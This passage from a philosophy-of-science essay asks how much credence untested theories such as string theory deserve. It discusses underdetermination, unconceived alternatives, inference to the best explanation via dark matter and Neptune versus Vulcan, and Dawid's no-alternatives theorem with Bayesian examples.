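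Logic doesn't require credence to be divided evenly among rival theories, though. A string theorist can say that string theory deserves most of it because it has achieved more, such as yielding general relativity at low energies. But the candidates have achieved different things, so which looks better depends on which achievement one thinks matters more. *Strings, loops and others* (1998), a survey by Carlo Rovelli, one of the founders of loop quantum gravity, describes string theory as superb at low energies. It describes loop quantum gravity as giving a compelling account of spacetime at the Planck scale but having difficulty connecting it to low-energy physics. That difficulty remains more than a quarter of a century later.

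Which theory of quantum gravity physicists favour seems to depend heavily on their training. Rovelli observed that string theory was popular among particle physicists and loop quantum gravity among specialists in general relativity. Butterfield and Isham say one might expect this because, without data, theorists rely on their own views about what a theory should look like and on mathematical techniques that worked in fields they take to be related. People in one programme often struggle to see the point of another, because a problem that one side thinks deep can seem irrelevant to the other. A physicist who finds string theory compelling, but would probably have found loop quantum gravity compelling after a different doctorate, therefore has a reason to trust that impression less.

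Philosophers distinguish underdetermination that later evidence could resolve from the kind that no evidence could. The first kind is common, and the sensible response is to wait for more evidence. Theories of quantum gravity face at least the first kind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the prospects for decisive evidence are poor, a promise to believe whichever theory wins may mean little. Nobody knows how long it will take to test quantum gravity.

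The problem also arises inside string theory. Physicists have found that some versions of it are dual to one another: they give the same predictions although they appear to describe different things. Dawid and Franzmann (2025), in *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory*, illustrate duality with a small quantum system that has four basic states. One can describe it as a single object with four energy levels, or as two interacting two-state objects in a magnetic field. The two descriptions give the same energies, and a rule translates every measurement on one into a measurement on the other. The mathematics alone does not settle whether there is one object or two. In string theory, dual descriptions can differ about the basic objects, their interactions and even the structure of spacetime. Someone certain that string theory was correct would still not know which of these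 to believe in.

Some philosophers respond that we should believe only in the structure that dual descriptions share. Dawid and Franzmann go further and separate realism from claims about which objects exist. They take realism about a theory to mean trusting its full formal structure and its viability, and they confine talk of particular objects to situations in which observers have access to the world. This is a coherent way to be a realist about string theory, but it gives up the claim that the world is fundamentally made of strings. It also doesn't help us choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity, since no one has shown that the two are dual.

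The better reply is that rival theories often share implications. According to Lam and Wüthrich, many theories of quantum gravity assume or imply that the basic structures of the world are not in space and time. If four of the five candidates in the earlier example implied this, someone with a credence of 0.14 in each would have a credence of at least 0.56 in it. The existence of rivals is therefore a strong reason to doubt specific posits such as strings, but a much weaker reason to doubt what the rivals agree on.

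### Theories nobody has thought of

The true theory may not be among the candidates. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that this is the usual situation in fundamental science. Scientists repeatedly accepted a theory because they had eliminated every rival they could think of. Later scientists came to prefer a theory that nobody had thought of at the time, though the original evidence supported it just as well. Stanford infers that people are bad at thinking of all the serious possibilities, and that today's fundamental theories probably also have equally good alternatives that nobody has conceived. *What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty 2007) describes this problem of unconceived alternatives as a combination of underdetermination and an induction from history.

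Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules, and that these gather in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. On this view, children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies produce the material that forms them. Darwin does not seem to have considered that parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same line of hereditary material, as biologists now think. The family resemblances he knew of would have fitted that idea equally well.

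The argument applies with special force to a theory that has not been tested, because a good test counts against unconceived theories as well as known ones. Suppose someone gives a theory T a credence of 0.2, its known rivals 0.3 between them, and all unconceived theories 0.5. Now T makes a precise and surprising prediction, which has a probability of only 0.05 if T is false, whether or not anyone has thought of the true theory. If the prediction succeeds, Bayes' rule gives

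P(T|E) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.2/0.24 ≈ 0.83

The share for unconceived theories falls from 0.5 to about 0.10. Nobody had to think of those theories in order to reduce their probability.

Without such a test, the shares of probability held by the theory and its unconceived rivals stay the same. Existing data cannot change them, because the unconceived theories that matter would fit those data too. The calculation does contain a guess, since nobody can work out how probable a result is under theories that no one has formulated. But it is reasonable to think that most of them would not imply a bright spot in the middle of a shadow.

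The candidate theories of quantum gravity are also unfinished. Dawid, who is sympathetic to string theory, says that decades of intense work have not come close to producing a complete version. Butterfield and Isham mention a suggestion that the known string theories are special cases of a deeper theory, M-theory, whose concepts might be quite different from those of a string moving through spacetime. If so, the research programme could succeed even though the world is not fundamentally made of strings, and the true theory would be one that nobody today has fully conceived.

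Critics have attacked Stanford's argument for its historical sample and its notion of a relevant alternative. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes the induction as covering all scientific domains and periods. But what Darwin failed to imagine about heredity may reveal little about physicists who work in much larger numbers and under tight mathematical constraints. The notion of a relevant alternative still has no precise definition, according to *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction*. If trivial alternatives count, they are easy to produce, for example by adding an undetectable particle to a theory or supposing that Newton's whole universe is drifting through absolute space. Stanford needs alternatives that scientists would take seriously, which are hard to count before anyone has thought of them.

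The second objection matters less for quantum gravity, because a relevant alternative can be workably defined as a theory that agrees with general relativity and quantum theory wherever they have passed tests, but conflicts with the current candidates about what exists. Nobody knows how many such theories there are, but evidence can bear on the question. If hundreds of able people look for alternatives for decades and find few, that may be a sign that few exist, or that the problem is too hard for them. The second explanation would fit the lack of even one complete theory.

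### Hypotheses without data to guide them

Curiel argues that all research on quantum gravity follows a model of science that Christiaan Huygens set out in the seventeenth century, and that this model supports much less confidence than its users suppose. In this model, which philosophers call the hypothetico-deductive method, a scientist starts with a hypothesis about hidden causes, deduces its consequences and checks them against experience. Huygens thought that enough successful checks could make a hypothesis almost as certain as a proof.

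Isaac Newton recommended establishing the properties of things by experiment before looking for hypotheses to explain them. He warned that one can always devise many hypotheses to fit the same facts. In his early research on light, he passed a narrow round beam of sunlight through a prism and found that it spread into a long band of colours. Further experiments showed that sunlight is a mixture of rays, that a given prism bends each kind of ray by a fixed amount, and that each kind always has the same colour. These findings did not depend on whether light consists of waves or particles.

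Curiel thinks that the great revolutions in physics, with the possible exception of Copernicus's, followed Newton's pattern of starting from a body of puzzling data. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, had Michael Faraday's experiments on electricity and magnetism. The search for quantum gravity has no comparable data. Rovelli had claimed that theoretical physics has typically made its greatest advances in situations like today's, in which physicists know two general facts about the world, quantum mechanics and general relativity, and need to work out what follows from them together. Curiel answers that both theories already agree with every experiment, which was not true of the theories that earlier revolutions replaced. Without data to constrain them, physicists choose hypotheses by philosophical taste, as Huygens did when he insisted that every cause in nature must be mechanical.

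A scientist who starts from a favourite hypothesis may also keep adjusting it to save it. In 1871 Francis Galton tested Darwin's gemmules by transfusing blood between rabbits of different breeds and then breeding from them. The offspring showed no sign of the other breed. Darwin replied, fairly, that his published account had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood, but this left his hypothesis harder to test. Every prediction depends on extra assumptions like the one Galton made about blood, and when a prediction fails, a scientist can usually blame one of them instead of the hypothesis. Curiel sees the same danger in a proposal to adapt models from loop quantum gravity to new observations of distant gamma-ray bursts. He would have preferred researchers to start with what the observations revealed about space.

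Curiel concludes that theories of quantum gravity are "extremely tentative hypotheses" and that none has more scientific merit than another. He thinks the research should continue, because no better method is available, but he wants physicists to be more honest about how little it has established.

The conclusion that these theories are tentative is sound, but Curiel's attack on testing hypotheses by their predictions goes too far. He holds that even a successful prediction gives a hypothesis very little support, because someone clever can always invent another with the same consequence. He applies this to loop quantum gravity, which implies that a surface can have only certain areas, each a sum of terms proportional to √(j(j + 1)), where j is 1/2, 1, 3/2 and so on. Even if physicists measured these areas and found the predicted values, he says, the theory as a whole would gain only weak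 credibility. That is hard to accept. Few rival theories would have led anyone to expect those particular values, so finding them would greatly raise the theory's probability. Someone could invent a rival afterwards to match the values, but it would gain no support from having predicted them.

Hypotheses have also come first in some of the most successful cases. Pauli proposed the neutrino 26 years before anyone reported detecting it. Paul Dirac predicted the positron, a positively charged counterpart of the electron, from the mathematics of his theory. Butterfield and Isham note that he pictured it as a hole in a sea of electrons with negative energy, and that he at first took the holes to be protons. His equation led to a real particle, but his first account of what the equation described was wrong. Huygens published a wave theory of light in 1690, and Fresnel built on it more than a century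 later. It would have been a mistake to abandon the idea in the meantime, or to be sure of it before experiments such as Arago's. The lack of checked predictions should limit confidence in theories of quantum gravity, whichever method produced them.

String theorists have become more modest in their claims. Dawid recalls that in the 1990s they presented the theory as a decisive breakthrough and expected to understand it fully soon. In the early 2000s, physicists from rival programmes objected that every untested theory of quantum gravity was mere speculation. Many string theorists now defend their work as worth pursuing, without stressing how likely it is to be correct. Dawid adds that the arguments for the theory's viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. If so, string theorists have mainly changed how they describe their evidence in public.

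### How far credence should fall

Someone who cannot assess the physics might look for a standard based on agreement among scientists. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) argues that a claim will never be overturned if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. According to him, no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. *Second level evidence for future proof science* explains that he relies on scientists' judgement because the evidence itself is often too vast and specialised for any single scientist to master.

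String theory falls far short of this standard. In the survey by Afshordi and colleagues, fewer than a fifth of respondents chose it as the best candidate, and anyone who thought it an established fact would presumably have chosen it. Among the specialists at the conference that Chen and colleagues surveyed, string theory received 21% of the votes, and 51% of those who answered chose "other" or "no opinion". But Vickers offers a sufficient condition for a claim to be secure, so a claim that fails to meet it could still be quite probable.

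Together, the four arguments make a strong case against full belief in any particular theory of quantum gravity, but they don't require a credence near zero. Only the argument from unconceived alternatives could justify one that low, and only if there were a great many such alternatives, each about as plausible as the theories we have. No one has shown that there are. If there are a handful of serious candidates and we make a large allowance for theories not yet conceived, a credence of 0.1 in one of the candidates would be easy to defend.

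Someone with a credence of 0.1 in string theory has a credence of 0.9 that it is false. This need not amount to disbelief, just as being nearly certain that a lottery ticket will lose need not amount to believing that it will. A person can therefore think string theory is unlikely and still suspend judgement about it.

The difference between a low credence and a negligible one would matter if a theory were eventually tested. Suppose string theory predicted a result that had a probability of 0.05 if the theory were false, and the result was then observed. Someone who started with a credence of 0.1 should raise it to about 0.69, while someone who started at one in a million should raise it only to about one in 50,000.

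## Whether a good explanation can be believed before it is tested

A physicist whose credence in string theory is far above 0.1 might defend that credence by pointing to how much the theory explains. People often reason this way. Someone who hears scratching in the wall and keeps losing cheese concludes that a mouse has moved in, without having seen it. In this kind of reasoning, called inference to the best explanation, we infer that a hypothesis is true because it explains the facts better than its known rivals. Many realists think that belief in electrons rests on the same kind of inference. If they are right, belief in a theory might be warranted before anyone has tested it.

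### Inference to the best explanation

The philosopher Michael Devitt defends realism by arguing that our observations are just what we would expect if there were atoms, and that the existence of atoms best explains them. He is explaining the behaviour of gases, crystals and other observable things, rather than the success of theories, as in the no-miracles argument. He considers it an advantage that scientists make the same inference themselves, so realism needs no special philosophical reasoning.

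The mouse example comes from van Fraassen, who thinks it doesn't justify belief in unobservables. Mice are observable, so believing that there is a mouse amounts to believing that everything observable is as if there were one. Believing in atoms goes further than believing that everything observable is as if there were atoms, and someone could follow a rule of only ever believing the latter. Everyday reasoning fits both this rule and the realist's rule of believing the best explanation, so it can't show that the realist's rule is right. The mouse also differs from an untested theory in practice, because the householder can test for it by setting a trap.

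Stathis Psillos, another leading defender of the inference, applies it to the parts of a mature theory that were indispensable to its successful predictions. He ranks explanations by standards such as how well they fit with background knowledge and how many facts they cover with few assumptions. On his view, we should accept the best explanation as approximately true, not merely as more probable than before. Allzén (2021), in *Scientific Realism and Empirical Confirmation*, argues that this causes problems when nobody has detected the entity being posited, using dark matter as the example.

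### The evidence for dark matter

Dark matter is hypothetical matter that does not emit or absorb light, so astronomers infer its existence only from its gravity. According to the standard model of cosmology, it makes up about 27% of the mass and energy in the universe, while ordinary matter makes up about 5%. Antoniou (2025), in *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?*, traces how the evidence built up. In 1933 Fritz Zwicky found that the galaxies in the Coma cluster were moving much faster than their visible mass could account for. He concluded that the cluster contained about 400 times as much mass as its visible galaxies, but most astronomers attributed the discrepancy to measurement errors.

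Stronger evidence came from the rotation of individual galaxies. A star on a circular orbit at distance r from the centre of a galaxy moves at a speed of roughly v = √(GM/r), where M is the mass inside its orbit. Beyond the visible edge of the galaxy, M should stop growing, so v should fall, just as the outer planets move more slowly than the inner ones. In 1980 Vera Rubin and her colleagues published measurements of 21 spiral galaxies, and in all of them the speed stayed about the same far from the centre. If v is constant, M must grow in proportion to r, so there must be a lot of mass where there is hardly any light.

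Dark matter also helped explain how galaxies formed. For the first few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, the pressure of light kept ordinary matter from clumping. To form today's galaxies in the time available, ordinary matter alone would have had to start out quite uneven. That unevenness should show up in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from that period, but astronomers found the radiation too smooth. Dark matter is not affected by the pressure of light, so it could have started clumping earlier, from much smaller variations. In the early 1990s, the COBE satellite detected variations of about the size this explanation required.

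In 2006 astronomers published detailed measurements of the Bullet Cluster, a pair of galaxy clusters that had passed through each other. Most of the ordinary matter in a cluster is hot gas, and the clusters' gas clouds had collided and fallen behind their galaxies. But the bending of light from more distant galaxies showed that most of the mass had carried on with the clusters' own galaxies.

The main alternative to dark matter is that the law of gravity is wrong. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed that Newton's laws fail at very low accelerations, and his theory, MOND, predicts the rotation of galaxies very well. In *Cosmological realism*, Merritt (2021) describes a choice between two empirically successful theories that contradict each other about what exists. But MOND does much less well outside galaxies. Observations of gravitational waves ruled out one leading relativistic version in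 2017, and MOND still needs some unseen matter to explain the Bullet Cluster. According to the review *Dark Matter* (2024), no convincing modification of gravity reproduces all the anomalies.

Nobody has yet detected dark matter except through its gravity. Antoniou (2023), in *Robustness and Dark-Matter Observation*, describes three other kinds of search. Physicists use underground detectors to look for dark matter particles hitting atomic nuclei, telescopes to look for debris from dark matter particles destroying one another in space, and the Large Hadron Collider to look for collisions in which energy seems to vanish. In 2025 the team behind LUX-ZEPLIN, a liquid-xenon detector deep under South Dakota, reported the tightest limits yet on the heavy, weakly interacting particles that many physicists had favoured. Detectors of this kind are now sensitive enough to pick up neutrinos from the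 Sun, which will make a faint dark matter signal harder to recognise. Allzén's *Dark Matter Realism* (2026) still treats dark matter as lacking the kind of confirmation that particle physicists usually expect.

### Allzén's puzzle

Inference to the best explanation applies even to things that no one has detected. Dark matter meets every condition Psillos sets. The theory is mature, dark matter was indispensable to successful predictions about how matter is spread across the universe, and it explains many different facts with one assumption while leaving general relativity intact. Because Psillos's version of the inference has no degrees, a realist who follows him should already believe in dark matter as fully as if someone had detected it. A detection could then add nothing to the realist's justification. But physicists would expect a detection to win a Nobel Prize, and it seems absurd that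 it should make no difference to whether anyone ought to believe in dark matter.

The obvious reply is that a realist can believe for now that something plays the role of dark matter, and wait for a detection to show whether it consists of axions (a very light hypothetical particle), heavier particles or something else. Allzén thinks this reply fails for two reasons. First, if "dark matter" means only whatever causes the anomalies, the belief is too easy to get right. Astronomers around 1930 used the term for things like burnt-out stars and dark clouds, and on this view they were already talking about today's exotic particles. Second, the reply works only while several candidates remain. If physicists ruled out every candidate except axions, the realist would have to believe in axions by the same inference, although nobody had detected one.

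Chemists were once in a similar position with isomers, which are compounds with the same elements in the same proportions but different properties. In 1874 Joseph Le Bel and Jacobus van 't Hoff explained the difference by supposing that the atoms are arranged differently in space, and nobody could see another way to explain it. Yet being the only available explanation was not enough to warrant full belief, because Perrin's experiments more than thirty years later strengthened the case for atoms.

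Dark matter is a much stronger candidate for belief than strings. Allzén calls it unconfirmed because nobody has detected it, but the hypothesis has passed tests it could have failed, such as COBE's. String theory has passed none, so Psillos's rule does not require belief in strings. A realist who required only a good explanation, and not successful predictions, would lack this reason for withholding belief in strings.

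### Degrees of belief and the demand for detection

Allzén suggests that realists let explanation raise a hypothesis's probability instead of establishing its truth. Suppose the evidence so far justifies a credence of 0.9 in dark matter. Suppose also that a set of experiments has a 30% chance of detecting it if it exists, and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. A detection would raise the credence to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.0001), or about 0.9996. The chance of being wrong would fall from one in ten to about one in 2,700, so the detection would be far from redundant. Finding nothing would lower the credence only to about 0.86, because the experiments would miss so many kinds of dark matter.

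Philosophers have proposed several ways to combine explanation with probability. Jonathan Weisberg would give better explanations higher priors, while Leah Henderson argues that Bayesian reasoning already leads to a preference for good explanations. Psillos objects that priors stop mattering once enough evidence comes in, so explanation would have little influence, and that no probability, however high, entitles anyone to accept a theory outright. Allzén replies that this second point is an advantage when nobody has detected what the theory posits. The objection about priors also doesn't apply to an untested theory, because there is not yet enough evidence to outweigh them. But much of the credence in such a theory then depends on whether explaining well is a sign of truth.

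Another option is to make detection a further condition of belief. Vaynberg (2024), in *Realism and the detection of dark matter*, accepts this condition but argues that astronomers have already met it. The standard model of cosmology requires dark matter to be electrically neutral, to differ from ordinary matter, and to respond to gravity like a fluid whose parts pass through one another without colliding, but it does not require any specific kind of particle. The unseen mass in the Bullet Cluster behaved this way, so Vaynberg counts the measurements of light bent by the cluster as a detection of dark matter.

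Vaynberg acknowledges a difficulty with using gravity to detect dark matter. Astronomers locate the mass in a cluster by applying general relativity, but to check general relativity at that scale they would need to know where the mass is. This weakens the evidence from the Bullet Cluster but does not destroy it, because anyone who rejects dark matter still has to explain why light bends most strongly in places away from most of the ordinary matter.

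Niels Martens thinks it is too early to be a realist about dark matter, for a different reason. As Vaynberg and Allzén describe his view, believing in a specific candidate would go beyond the evidence, and the candidates have too little in common for a belief in dark matter in general to be meaningful. If dark matter is a particle, for example, its mass could be anywhere from about 10⁻²² to 10¹³ electronvolts. Vaynberg answers that the short list of properties is enough to make the belief meaningful. In *Dark Matter Realism*, Allzén objects that the list fits some things that are not dark matter and excludes some that could be. Ordinary neutrinos, for example, seem to fit it but are too light to account for the anomalies, while some candidates still under consideration are excluded because their particles collide with one another.

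Allzén adds that his objection is no reason to suspend belief in dark matter. Antoniou thinks that detecting a particle would provide the strongest justification, and that it is largely subjective whether the Bullet Cluster and the background radiation are enough without it, though most physicists seem to think they are. Martens's point is a good reason to be clear about what one believes, but a weaker reason to believe nothing. The claim that the universe contains a great deal of mass that is not ordinary matter has little content, but enough that supporters of MOND deny it.

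### Neptune and Vulcan

Two nineteenth-century cases show how the same inference can succeed or fail. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) recounts Urbain Le Verrier's remark that astronomers had tried every possible hypothesis about the cause almost as soon as they began to suspect one. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently worked out that an unknown planet could be pulling Uranus off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin received a letter from Le Verrier and found Neptune the same evening. According to *A History of Dark Matter* (2016), it was within 1 degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

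Le Verrier also studied Mercury. He found that the point of its orbit closest to the Sun moves around the Sun by 38 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allowed. (A second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree.) Simon Newcomb later put the figure at 43, as *New effective theories of gravitation and their phenomenological consequences* (2021) reports. Le Verrier proposed that another planet, Vulcan, lay between Mercury and the Sun, and one observer reported seeing it. But Le Verrier admitted that the reported object was not massive enough to explain the anomaly, according to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), and Vulcan did not appear when astronomers predicted it would. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra 43 seconds without another planet.

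Astronomers could see some differences between the two cases before they knew how either would turn out. Neptune would be faint and far away, so they could easily have overlooked it. A planet inside Mercury's orbit should have been seen during eclipses or when it crossed the Sun, so the lack of reliable sightings already counted against Vulcan.

Le Verrier also had more informative data for Neptune. Uranus had run ahead of its predicted position as it caught up with the slower outer planet, and had fallen behind after passing it. Le Verrier used this changing pattern to work out where to look. Mercury's anomaly was a single steady drift. A heavier planet nearer the Sun or a lighter one nearer Mercury could have produced the same drift, so astronomers could not use it to work out where Vulcan should be. A cautious astronomer could therefore have been fairly confident of Neptune in advance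 and much less confident of Vulcan.

By these standards dark matter looks more like Neptune than Vulcan. Several kinds of observation point to roughly the same amount of it, and it would be hard to see. But like Vulcan, it has not been found where many people most expected it.

### The best of a bad lot

Vulcan was arguably the best explanation of Mercury's orbit that anyone had in 1859, because nobody had yet thought of the true one, general relativity. Van Fraassen raised the general problem in 1989. Inference to the best explanation ranks only the hypotheses people have thought of, and the highest-ranked may be the best of a bad lot. Before inferring that it is true, we need a reason to think that the truth is probably among the hypotheses we have. This objection resembles Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives, but it does not depend on the history of science.

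Peter Lipton replied that we should believe the best explanation only if it is also a good one. That rule would have counted against believing in Vulcan, since Newcomb gave strong arguments against extra matter between Mercury and the Sun. But it would still have allowed belief in Newton's theory of gravity, which was an excellent explanation of almost everything else in the solar system.

Lipton and Psillos also point out that scientists use background theories to decide which hypotheses to take seriously, and that if those theories are largely true, the hypotheses are more likely to include the true one. This argument is persuasive when a chemist is working out the structure of a new compound. But when astronomers tried to explain Mercury's orbit, their background theory was wrong. In quantum gravity the background theories are general relativity and quantum theory, and physicists expect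 at least one of them to fail at the Planck scale.

Psillos also applies the objection to van Fraassen's own position. A constructive empiricist who accepts a theory as empirically adequate has likewise chosen it from a limited set, and the empirically adequate theory may be one that nobody has thought of. This is a fair criticism of constructive empiricism, but it does not help string theorists, because it extends the doubt about their theory's truth to its empirical adequacy.

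Some philosophers think that, before a theory is tested, a long and unsuccessful search for alternatives can give us reason to believe that the explanations already considered include the true one. A successful test, such as Galle's sighting of Neptune, makes such a reason unnecessary.

### Elegance, unity and mathematical fertility

String theorists have no observation like Galle's, but they often say that their theory is too elegant or too mathematically fruitful to be wrong. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) argues that untested theories can gain substantial support, but he does not count elegance, beauty or simplicity as significant evidence. Judgements about these qualities are vague and subjective because there is no clear way to measure them. Elegance is also a feature of the theory, not an observation about the world. Inferring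 that an elegant theory will agree with future data requires assuming that elegant theories are more likely to be true, which is a dogma unless observations support it.

One could look for such observations by checking whether elegant theories have done better in the past. General relativity is often cited as an elegant theory that succeeded. But Johannes Kepler explained the spacing of the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another, and that theory was elegant but wrong. Without an agreed measure of elegance, people can easily remember the successes as elegant and the failures as contrived. Dawid allows that a sense of elegance may guide a physicist's choice of what to work on when there are no stronger arguments.

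Unity is more plausibly evidence, at least when a theory implies that separate measurements should agree. Suppose that two measurements could each give any of ten equally likely values. They would agree one time in ten if their causes were unrelated, but every time if a single cause made them match. A match therefore favours the single cause by a factor of ten. Dark matter has support of this kind, because estimates based on the background radiation and on the motions of galaxies in clusters give similar amounts of it. String theory describes all the forces in one framework, but nobody has yet used it to derive a match between independent measurements.

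Rickles (2010) makes the case for mathematical fertility in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*. Physicists usually suppose that six of string theory's ten dimensions curl up into tiny shapes called Calabi–Yau manifolds. They discovered that these shapes come in pairs, and that string theory on one is dual to string theory on the other. This duality, called mirror symmetry, lets physicists replace a hard calculation on one shape with an easier one on its partner.

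In 1991 Philip Candelas and his colleagues applied mirror symmetry to a problem in pure geometry, counting the curves of each degree on a Calabi–Yau shape defined by an equation of the fifth degree. (The degree measures how complicated a curve is, and straight lines have degree 1.) Mathematicians already knew of 2,875 curves of degree 1 and 609,250 of degree 2. For degree 3 the string calculation gave 317,206,375. Two mathematicians had found a different number by computer, but after correcting an error in their program, they got the physicists' answer.

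Rickles bases a mathematical version of the no-miracles argument on such results. In his view, correct and surprising results that follow from string theory's physical principles make the theory more credible, though not as much as a successful experiment would.

The physicist Lee Smolin offers Lord Kelvin's theory of atoms as a counterexample. In the 1860s Kelvin suggested that atoms were knotted tubes in the ether, the medium then thought to carry light. His idea led Peter Guthrie Tait to classify knots, which began a lasting branch of mathematics, but atoms are not knots. Rickles answers that Kelvin's idea had some merit, because knots have since become important in other parts of physics, and that the theory's fertility was a reason to believe it until better evidence came along. But if fertility would have made us more confident that atoms were knots, it is a poor guide to what exists.

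Dawid objects that nobody has explained why a fertile theory should be more likely to be viable. Nineteenth-century mathematicians arguably found spaces of many dimensions fertile because those spaces went beyond what seemed physically realistic.

Bayes' rule suggests a further problem, because the number of degree-3 curves is a mathematical truth and would be 317,206,375 whether or not the world contained strings. The calculation is some evidence that string theory is mathematically consistent, which it must be to be true, but endless consistent theories describe worlds that do not exist. Rickles says only that string theory's virtues make it more credible and make it rational to work on, and the second claim is much easier to defend than the first.

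## Arguing from the failure to find alternatives

A theory's elegance or mathematical fertility is a poor guide to whether physicists have overlooked a better one. String theorists have another argument that addresses this worry directly. Physicists have spent decades looking for a theory that unites gravity with the other forces, and many string theorists think theirs is the only serious candidate found so far. If that is because few such theories are possible, string theory has a good chance of being right.

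People reason in the same way about crosswords. A solver who can think of only one word that fits the clue and the letters already in the grid feels fairly sure of it, and surer still if several friends try and fail to find another. How sure the solver should be depends on how good the friends are at crosswords. If the clue calls for an obscure chemical term and none of them knows any chemistry, their failure is only weak evidence that no other word fits.

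*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) turns this reasoning into a theorem. The evidence it considers, that scientists have not found an alternative to a theory, is unusual because the theory does not predict it. String theory, for example, has implications about particles and forces, but not about whether physicists will think of a rival to it. Dawid uses the term "meta-empirical assessment" for judging a theory by observations about the research process, and the no-alternatives argument is its simplest form.

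### The theorem

The theorem concerns a theory H and four variables:

- T is the claim that H is empirically adequate.
- Y is the number of alternatives to H that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Yₖ is the claim that there are exactly k.
- F is the claim that scientists have found no alternative despite a long and energetic search.
- D is the difficulty of finding one, which depends on the complexity of the problem, the cleverness of the scientists and the tools they have. Dⱼ is the claim that the difficulty is at level j, and higher levels are harder.

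An alternative has to satisfy the theoretical constraints scientists impose, fit the existing data, and differ from H in its predictions for some set of future experiments. Theories that make exactly the same predictions count as one. So do theories that differ only in a detail such as a parameter's value, because otherwise anyone could produce alternatives by changing a number. Dawid and colleagues leave finer questions about what counts as a separate theory to scientists, who often argue at the level of general principles. Before 2012, for example, particle physicists saw no alternative to the Higgs mechanism, which gives elementary particles their mass, but they knew it could take several forms.

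Since H implies nothing about F, the failure to find alternatives can bear on T only indirectly, through Y. If there are few alternatives, scientists are more likely to find none. The theory they did find is also more likely to be adequate, because there were fewer wrong theories for them to arrive at instead. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. P(T | Yₖ, F) = P(T | Yₖ). Someone who already knew how many alternatives exist would learn nothing more about T from the failure to find them.
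2. P(Yₖ and Dⱼ) = P(Yₖ) × P(Dⱼ). The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of finding them.
3. P(F | Yₖ, Dⱼ) never rises as k rises and never falls as j rises. More alternatives do not make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty does not make it less likely.
4. P(T | Yₖ) never rises as k rises. More alternatives do not make it more likely that scientists have found an adequate theory.
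5. For at least one pair of possible numbers i and k, with i smaller than k, T is more probable given Yᵢ than given Yₖ, and so is F at some possible level of difficulty. In other words, the number of alternatives makes some difference.

It follows that P(T|F) > P(T), so the failure to find an alternative confirms the theory in the Bayesian sense.

The proof is short. Write yₖ for P(Yₖ), dⱼ for P(Dⱼ), tₖ for P(T | Yₖ) and fₖⱼ for P(F | Yₖ, Dⱼ). F confirms T if P(T and F) is greater than P(T) × P(F), the value it would have if the two were unrelated. Using the first two assumptions, one can rewrite the difference as

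P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over every level of difficulty j and every pair of different numbers i and k. If i is smaller than k, assumptions 3 and 4 ensure that neither bracket is negative. If i is larger, neither bracket is positive. The product of the brackets is therefore never below zero, and assumption 5 guarantees that at least one term is above zero. T and F go together because a small number of alternatives makes both more probable, just as ice cream sales and sunburn go together because hot weather leads to both.

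A sceptic might say that every theory has infinitely many alternatives. Dawid and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows for this possibility, provided that T and F are no more probable with infinitely many alternatives than with any finite number. If the other assumptions hold, someone who is 99% confident that there are infinitely many alternatives must still count F as evidence for T, though it may be very weak evidence. Only someone certain that the number is infinite can dismiss F altogether.

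A person can be 99% sure that there are at most three alternatives, and certain that the number is finite, yet still have an infinite expected number of alternatives (the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities). This happens if the probability of there being k alternatives shrinks too slowly as k grows, for instance in proportion to 1/k². Dawid and colleagues show that suitable evidence can make an infinite expectation finite, but that no evidence can do the reverse. However, the expected number is a poor guide to T, which depends mainly on the probability that there are very few alternatives.

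### Few alternatives or a hard problem

The theorem guarantees that credence rises, but not that it rises much. Suppose that H has either zero, one or a hundred alternatives. Suppose also that exactly one of the possible theories is adequate and that scientists were equally likely to arrive at any of them, so P(T | Yₖ) is 1/(k + 1). The last two columns of the table give the probability of F for two levels of difficulty.

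| Number of alternatives | Prior probability | P(T) given that number | P(F) if scientists find each with chance 0.5 | P(F) if scientists find each with chance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.0099 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.37 |

Before the search, P(T) is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.0094, or about 0.039. Suppose scientists had an even chance of finding each alternative. If there were a hundred, they would almost certainly have found at least one, so their failure practically rules out that possibility. P(F) is then 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 and P(T and F) is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so P(T|F) is 0.67. But if they had only a 1% chance of finding each alternative, they would miss all hundred more than a third of the time, and F would raise the probability of T only to 0.08.

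Scientists rarely know how hard a problem is. If both levels of difficulty are equally likely at the start, F raises the probability of T from 0.039 to 0.12 and the probability that the problem is hard from 0.5 to 0.93. Someone who starts with these numbers should conclude that the problem is hard and that the theory is still probably wrong. Dawid and colleagues warn that F may support the difficulty of the problem more than the adequacy of the theory, and that the comparison depends on both the numbers and how one measures support. T gains more here in proportion, since its probability rises about threefold while that of a hard problem nearly doubles, but T's final probability of 0.12 matters more for deciding whether to believe the theory.

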